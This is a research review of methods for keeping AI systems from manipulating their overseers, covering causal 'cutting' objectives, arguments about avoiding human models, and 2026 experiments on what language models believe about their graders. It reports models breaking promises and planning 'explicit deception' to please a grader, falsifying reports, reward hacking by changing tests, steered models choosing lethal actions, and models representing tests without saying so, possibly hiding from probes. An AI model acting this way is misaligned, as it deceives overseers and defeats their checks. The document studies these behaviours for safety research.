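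The formula gives little weight to the explanation that a supervisor wants dangerous lifts and always fails to get them, because most random policies would serve that goal at least as well. This penalises one of the perverse explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but only by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. According to the proposal, that assumption may not hold well enough to recover goals a person would endorse. The search might also pick out a chess program or a thermometer instead of a person. The proposal's central difficulty is that researchers would have to find the operator's policy in a neural network and swap in others to see what would follow, so the human component would have to be replaceable.

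*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* suggests finding a concept such as "human values" that the AI already has, then training the AI to pursue it. This would be easier if the world model were a single module that stored all its concepts in a common format. The post gives theoretical reasons to expect such a module in advanced systems, but acknowledges contrary evidence from language models. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when the subject was Rome. Even a well-organised world model might contain several similar concepts. If researchers picked "what people say they value" instead of "what people value", the AI could satisfy it by changing what people say.

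### Cutting: planning as if deception could not work

Researchers could also leave the supervisor's beliefs and goals alone, and change which effects of a plan count towards its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this for what they call delicate parts of the world. These are things that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. If Z is the delicate part, an action a gets the score

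score(a) = expected reward if the AI does a, but Z develops as it would have under a default action

In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the person's position is the delicate part, the agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the delicate part but has no incentive to cause them.

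In the lift example, the supervisor's approval depends entirely on what she believes. If her belief is treated as the delicate part, the AI scores every plan as if she believed what she would have believed anyway, so repairing the brake scores no higher than doing nothing. It is better to treat whether the sensor works as the delicate part. The AI then scores the plan to disable the sensor as if the sensor still worked. The supervisor would see the warning, so disabling the sensor no longer raises the score, but repairing the brake still does because it turns the dashboard green.

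This depends on a correct causal model. If the supervisor also reads a maintenance log that the model leaves out, the AI can still gain by writing "no fault found" in it. Farquhar and colleagues list finding the right causal graph among the main obstacles, along with observing psychological states such as beliefs. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't measure the score, because it combines what happens after the AI acts with what would have happened to Z if the AI had acted differently. A simulator can calculate both. A factored world model could be that simulator, but any error in how it separates the human from the environment would carry over into the score.

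Removing the incentive to change something doesn't guarantee that it stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system, with users' tastes as the delicate part. The method slowed the drift in those tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Similarly, an honest AI that sends the supervisor a hundred accurate reports a day may leave her less well informed, even if it has no incentive to do so.

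### Removing: can an AI do without human models?

An AI could also use a good model of the overseer to deceive her. By comparing the real and informed supervisors' verdicts, it could calculate that her ignorance of the disabled sensor raises her approval by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. It could then search for plans that keep her ignorant as easily as researchers could use the comparison to catch such plans.

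In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge more work on AI systems that don't model people, partly because audits of their work would be more reliable. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city and experts find the design convincing. If the AI has no model of people, the experts' judgment is good evidence that the network would work. If it has a model of what people approve of, it may have shaped the design to win their approval, much as a student who has practised on past papers can do well without knowing the subject.

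They also argue that knowledge of people makes bugs more dangerous. An AI with a reversed objective could do more harm if that objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned puzzles. OpenAI had a small-scale bug of this kind while training a language model on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and overnight the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters were told to score lowest.

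A third argument is that modelling people is close to manipulating them. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), an edited transcript of a conversation, Scott Garrabrant explains that he mainly means someone looking inside the system would find the two hard to tell apart, not that an AI might suddenly switch from one to the other. It seems more feasible to him to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people.

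Rohin Shah, the other participant, accepts that avoiding human models would put an AI further from manipulation, but objects that it would also mean giving up oversight of how the AI reasons, because overseers teach the AI about themselves through their feedback. That oversight could make the AI much safer. Shah adds that AIs without human models would struggle with many useful tasks. He also expects some pressure to model people whatever the method, because an AI needs information about human preferences to do what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant partly anticipate this, noting that a transport network is for people and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them.

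By the end of that exchange, Shah and Garrabrant agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. In Bensinger, Shah summarises Garrabrant as believing that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, and that avoiding human models deserves effort because so few people work on it. Shah doubts that any plan with very little human modelling would succeed, but still favours steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

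The case for removing human models is weakest for AI systems that learn from human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant note that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to develop human models than one trained in artificial environments. Researchers would have to remove those models after training, which requires the models to be localised. The evidence from language models so far doesn't support that. When Han and colleagues zeroed their model's most specialised social neurons, it kept most of its accuracy on social tasks.

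Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing methods could be adapted to use feedback from an algorithm instead of a human. This would reduce the need to model people, but it would also give the AI a reason to model the algorithm. And an AI can exploit an overseer without representing her separately. For example, an AI that learned only from the lifts' operating records might find that lifts stop running after a warning but keep running when a sensor is disabled. Its environment component would then include the supervisor's habit of closing faulty lifts, and the AI could learn to disable sensors without any model of the person who reads the dashboard.

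## What happens when a model's beliefs about its overseer are changed?

Researchers have begun to change what language models believe about their overseers. Most of this work concerns graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs. Some researchers train a model on documents about what its grader rewards, and others alter its activations directly. Both methods change behaviour, but it is harder to show that they change only the model's beliefs about the overseer.

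### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether models do what their users and developers want or what the models expect a grader to reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these because a good grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers made the two conflict.

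Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or treat it as a test. In one such attempt, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and forum threads that treat an invented fact as true, then trained the model under study on them. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

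At first, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about one authority at a time. In one case, they trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law requiring list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must want comprehensions too, and used them. That is a reasonable inference about people, but the change to the model's beliefs about one authority's preferences had spread to its beliefs about another's.

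The contrastive version of the method prevents this by specifying both preferences:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Train a second copy on documents that say the reverse.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and measure how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is a gap in log-odds:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

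Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates for the first and second copies. A positive gap means the grader's preference had more influence than the users'.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this error to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. Comparing the gap across versions of a model is therefore more informative than measuring it in one version.

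### A promise to a supervisor

The main experiments used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It can keep the promise and admit it can't finish, or break the promise and complete the task.

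One set of documents said that OpenAI's grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while its leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with the gap calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
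|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Switching from the second set of documents to the first roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late checkpoint. In a second test, the model could complete its task only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

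The 9 per cent figure offers limited reassurance, because the late checkpoint was again doing what the grader rewarded. In that condition, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished. In one run under the other condition, the checkpoint restated the leadership's view of broken commitments in its written reasoning, predicted that the grader would check only whether the code passed its tests, and described the plan it then followed as "explicit deception".

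Each comparison changes beliefs about two overseers at once, so the gap shows which overseer has more influence but not how much each has. For example, if the grader's preference shifted the log-odds by 5 and the leadership's shifted them by 1 in the opposite direction, the gap would be 4.

### Does the grader matter more than other authorities?

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) on 14 sets of coding tasks. With three style choices and two directions for each of the six pairs, they needed 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

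Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings with other authorities. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000 for each. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. But the trend varied between tasks. For coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

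The researchers also tested two models that had learned to get rewards by changing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding problems. Across the three pairings with the grader, the average effect on the use of comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. In Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned changing tests, which suggests that the training had made the models more sensitive to graders in general.

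Another explanation for the o3 trend is that later checkpoints use the documents more. The late checkpoint did mention them more often in its reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap in favour of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers. The trend also remained when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning.

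### What else did the documents change?

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises to well below its level before finetuning, even though they described the grader as having opposite preferences. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies cancels out any effect they share, but each copy's rate still includes it.

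Finetuning also weakened preferences unrelated to the coding styles in the documents. In a test of these preferences, the three versions of gpt-oss-120b chose the option their favoured authority wanted in 67 to 72 per cent of cases before finetuning, and in 37 to 46 per cent afterwards. They still chose that option about three times as often as the one either of the other authorities wanted. Some finetuned models also produced garbled text because they failed to stop. The researchers discarded those answers, though including them didn't change the o3 trend.

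The experiment did not broadly compare the original and finetuned models on unrelated prompts, so it can't establish that the overseer's preferences can be edited separately. Training a third copy on neutral documents of the same length and style would help show which changes come from finetuning itself. Researchers could then ask all the copies about the grader's preferences, the users' preferences and unrelated facts, and check whether the code they write still works.

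### Reading beliefs that a model doesn't state

A more targeted edit uses a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. It consists of two language models. The first converts an activation h into a short description, and the second converts the description back into an activation ĥ. They train together to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

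error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. But this formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true. They often contained false details about the text the model had read, although they were more reliable about its broad themes. Researchers can check those claims against the text, but they can't check descriptions of the model's beliefs this way.

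Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether signs that a model believes it is being tested appear when they should. They read descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Transcripts of tests were flagged more often than transcripts of real use, even when the model's own text hardly ever mentioned a test. Only two of 50 real coding sessions were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations. Test transcripts were flagged less often when the scenarios were made more realistic.

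They then changed what one model, Claude Opus 4.6, represented about its reward. A user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the prompt rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when that line was absent, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the activation at the end of that line and changed its statements that even numbers were rewarded into statements that even numbers were penalised. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference only at that point in the prompt.

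The model then gave odd numbers more often than after the researchers added a random direction, and it still always answered with a number. The edit is much narrower than training on thousands of documents. It replaced "reward" with "penalty", and the answer was a number, so it didn't work just by making the edited word more likely to appear in the answer. But the experiment measured only that number, so it doesn't show whether the edit changed anything besides the represented reward.

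### Grader awareness in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study of "grader awareness", meaning that the model represents that something will grade its work. The study used a version of the model that differed from the final one in ways that could affect the results.

Anthropic applied a natural language autoencoder at 50 random points in each transcript from its coding training. A Claude model then read the descriptions and their context, and judged whether the transcript showed unstated awareness of a grader. It also judged whether the model being trained had only registered that a grader existed or was considering how to satisfy it. Anthropic had also sorted the training environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders.

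Grader awareness was common in some of the high-risk environments, where it increased during training. Signs that the model was considering how to exploit the grader appeared almost only in those environments. The model almost never mentioned any of this in its own text. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Højmark and colleagues cite unstated grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

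Because the descriptions can be wrong, Anthropic also built probes from pairs of short prompts. One prompt said only that the assistant was writing code, and the other added that the code would be graded. The resulting direction matched the activations more closely in transcripts that the autoencoder had flagged. A third method, sparse autoencoders, which break activations into recurring features, failed to find grader awareness.

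Anthropic then steered the model away from three such directions while it worked in high-risk environments. The model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, and fell most when it was steered away from the direction that most specifically described exploiting a grader. This suggests that the content of the direction mattered, not just the disturbance that steering causes.

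The steering's side effects seem limited. Anthropic kept the steering weak enough that output quality hardly changed, and found that it mainly affected how solutions were presented, not their content. But Anthropic didn't measure the side effects. Grader awareness also doesn't fully explain the three habits. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, although grader awareness fell only modestly.

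### Who grades the answer, and what do they reward?

An edit can also affect much more than it was meant to. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) describes a direction built for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said an automated process would check the answer, and the other said a human would evaluate it.

Steering towards automated grading made the model more likely to choose an action that would kill someone in one simulated workplace, and to commit corporate espionage in another. In text adventures, the model sought more power and killed more often, though it deceived and manipulated other characters less. It also became less agreeable and gave more answers that it had identified as false in its reasoning. Its skills changed less. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell slightly with steering in either direction,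 and performance on 100 programming tasks didn't differ significantly between the two directions.

Whether a human or an automated process grades an answer shouldn't affect whether the model is willing to kill someone. The researchers suggest that the direction activates a different persona, perhaps one that treats the task as a game to exploit. But a commenter noticed that the prompts also differed in the grading criteria, since the automated process checked whether an answer was correct while the human judged its overall quality. The commenter repeated some of the tests with these two differences separated.

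In each cell below, the first number is for steering towards a human grader or overall quality, and the second is for steering towards an automated grader or correctness. For the random direction, the two numbers are for steering along it in opposite directions.

| Direction | Chose the lethal action | Reward-hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14%, 84% | 5, 32 |
| Who grades | 32%, 74% | 8, 30 |
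| What the grader checks | 22%, 92% | 11, 16 |
| Random | 54%, 36% | 17, 14 |

Reward hacking depended mainly on who was grading. The lethal choices are harder to interpret, because steering along the random direction also changed their rate by 18 points. With steering a third as strong, the random direction changed the rate by only 6 points. At that strength, what the grader checked changed the rate by 22 points, and who was grading had no effect on it.

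The original direction also partly matched one built from prompts in which a computer program or a person stored the answer without judging it (cosine similarity 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The direction that was supposed to represent the grader therefore also reflected what the grader rewarded and a general distinction between people and machines.

### Representing a test and mentioning it

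Researchers sometimes test for evaluation awareness by checking whether a model's output mentions being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the text and activations of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built an activation direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used it to distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

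At the best layer of every model, a randomly chosen benchmark question looked more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation more than 70 per cent of the time. Random directions did not separate the two this way. But conversations and benchmark questions differ in topic and wording, so the result doesn't prove that the direction represents an evaluator. A comparison with simple features of the text, like the one Garg used for user models, would help show whether those differences explain the result.

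The models rarely mentioned being tested. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of it, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for random directions. But steering towards the evaluation side of the direction made three of the four steered models mention tests more. This may have changed what the models represented about their situation, or just made words about evaluation more likely. Strong steering also made one model return empty answers at some settings.

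Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Mythos 5, using 200 simulated scenarios, three directions related to evaluation and five control directions from unrelated sentences. Steering away from one direction, based on descriptions of AIs that behave differently when observed, made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. But some control directions had comparable effects on misbehaviour, so part of the increase may have come from steering itself. Anthropic notes that another evaluation direction, which contrasted a simulated test with an ordinary conversation, may also affect the model's friendliness, which is a matter of style rather than a belief about the overseer.

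### Would training remove the representation or hide it?

If grader awareness affects behaviour in unwanted ways, developers could penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects that awareness. None of these experiments tested such a penalty. Anthropic used probes to monitor Mythos 5's training but never used their scores as a direct training signal.

A penalty may not remove the representation. In Anthropic's experiment, suppressing grader awareness lowered the model's reward, so information about the grader was useful in those environments. A penalty would discourage the form of that information that the probe detects, but the reward would still favour using the information. The probe's score could fall because the model had stopped using the information, or because it now represented it in a way that the probe missed. The second possibility is realistic because existing measures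 already disagree. For example, Anthropic's probe readings for evaluation awareness correlated only weakly with its autoencoder readings. Penalising statements about tests would be even less reliable, since Heidari and colleagues found that models can represent a test without mentioning it.

Changing what the grader rewards would reduce the incentive itself. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts a better grader can earn the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims.

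Their method could help show whether training against a probe removes the influence of the grader's preferences or only hides it from the probe. After that training, researchers could use documents to give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader, then confirm that both copies could recall them. If the copies behaved very differently, the grader's preferences would still be influencing the model, even if the probe detected nothing. If they behaved alike, that influence might be gone, or the documents might have failed to affect behaviour. To check, the researchers could repeat the test with the same documents on a model known to favour the grader and see whether its copies behaved differently.
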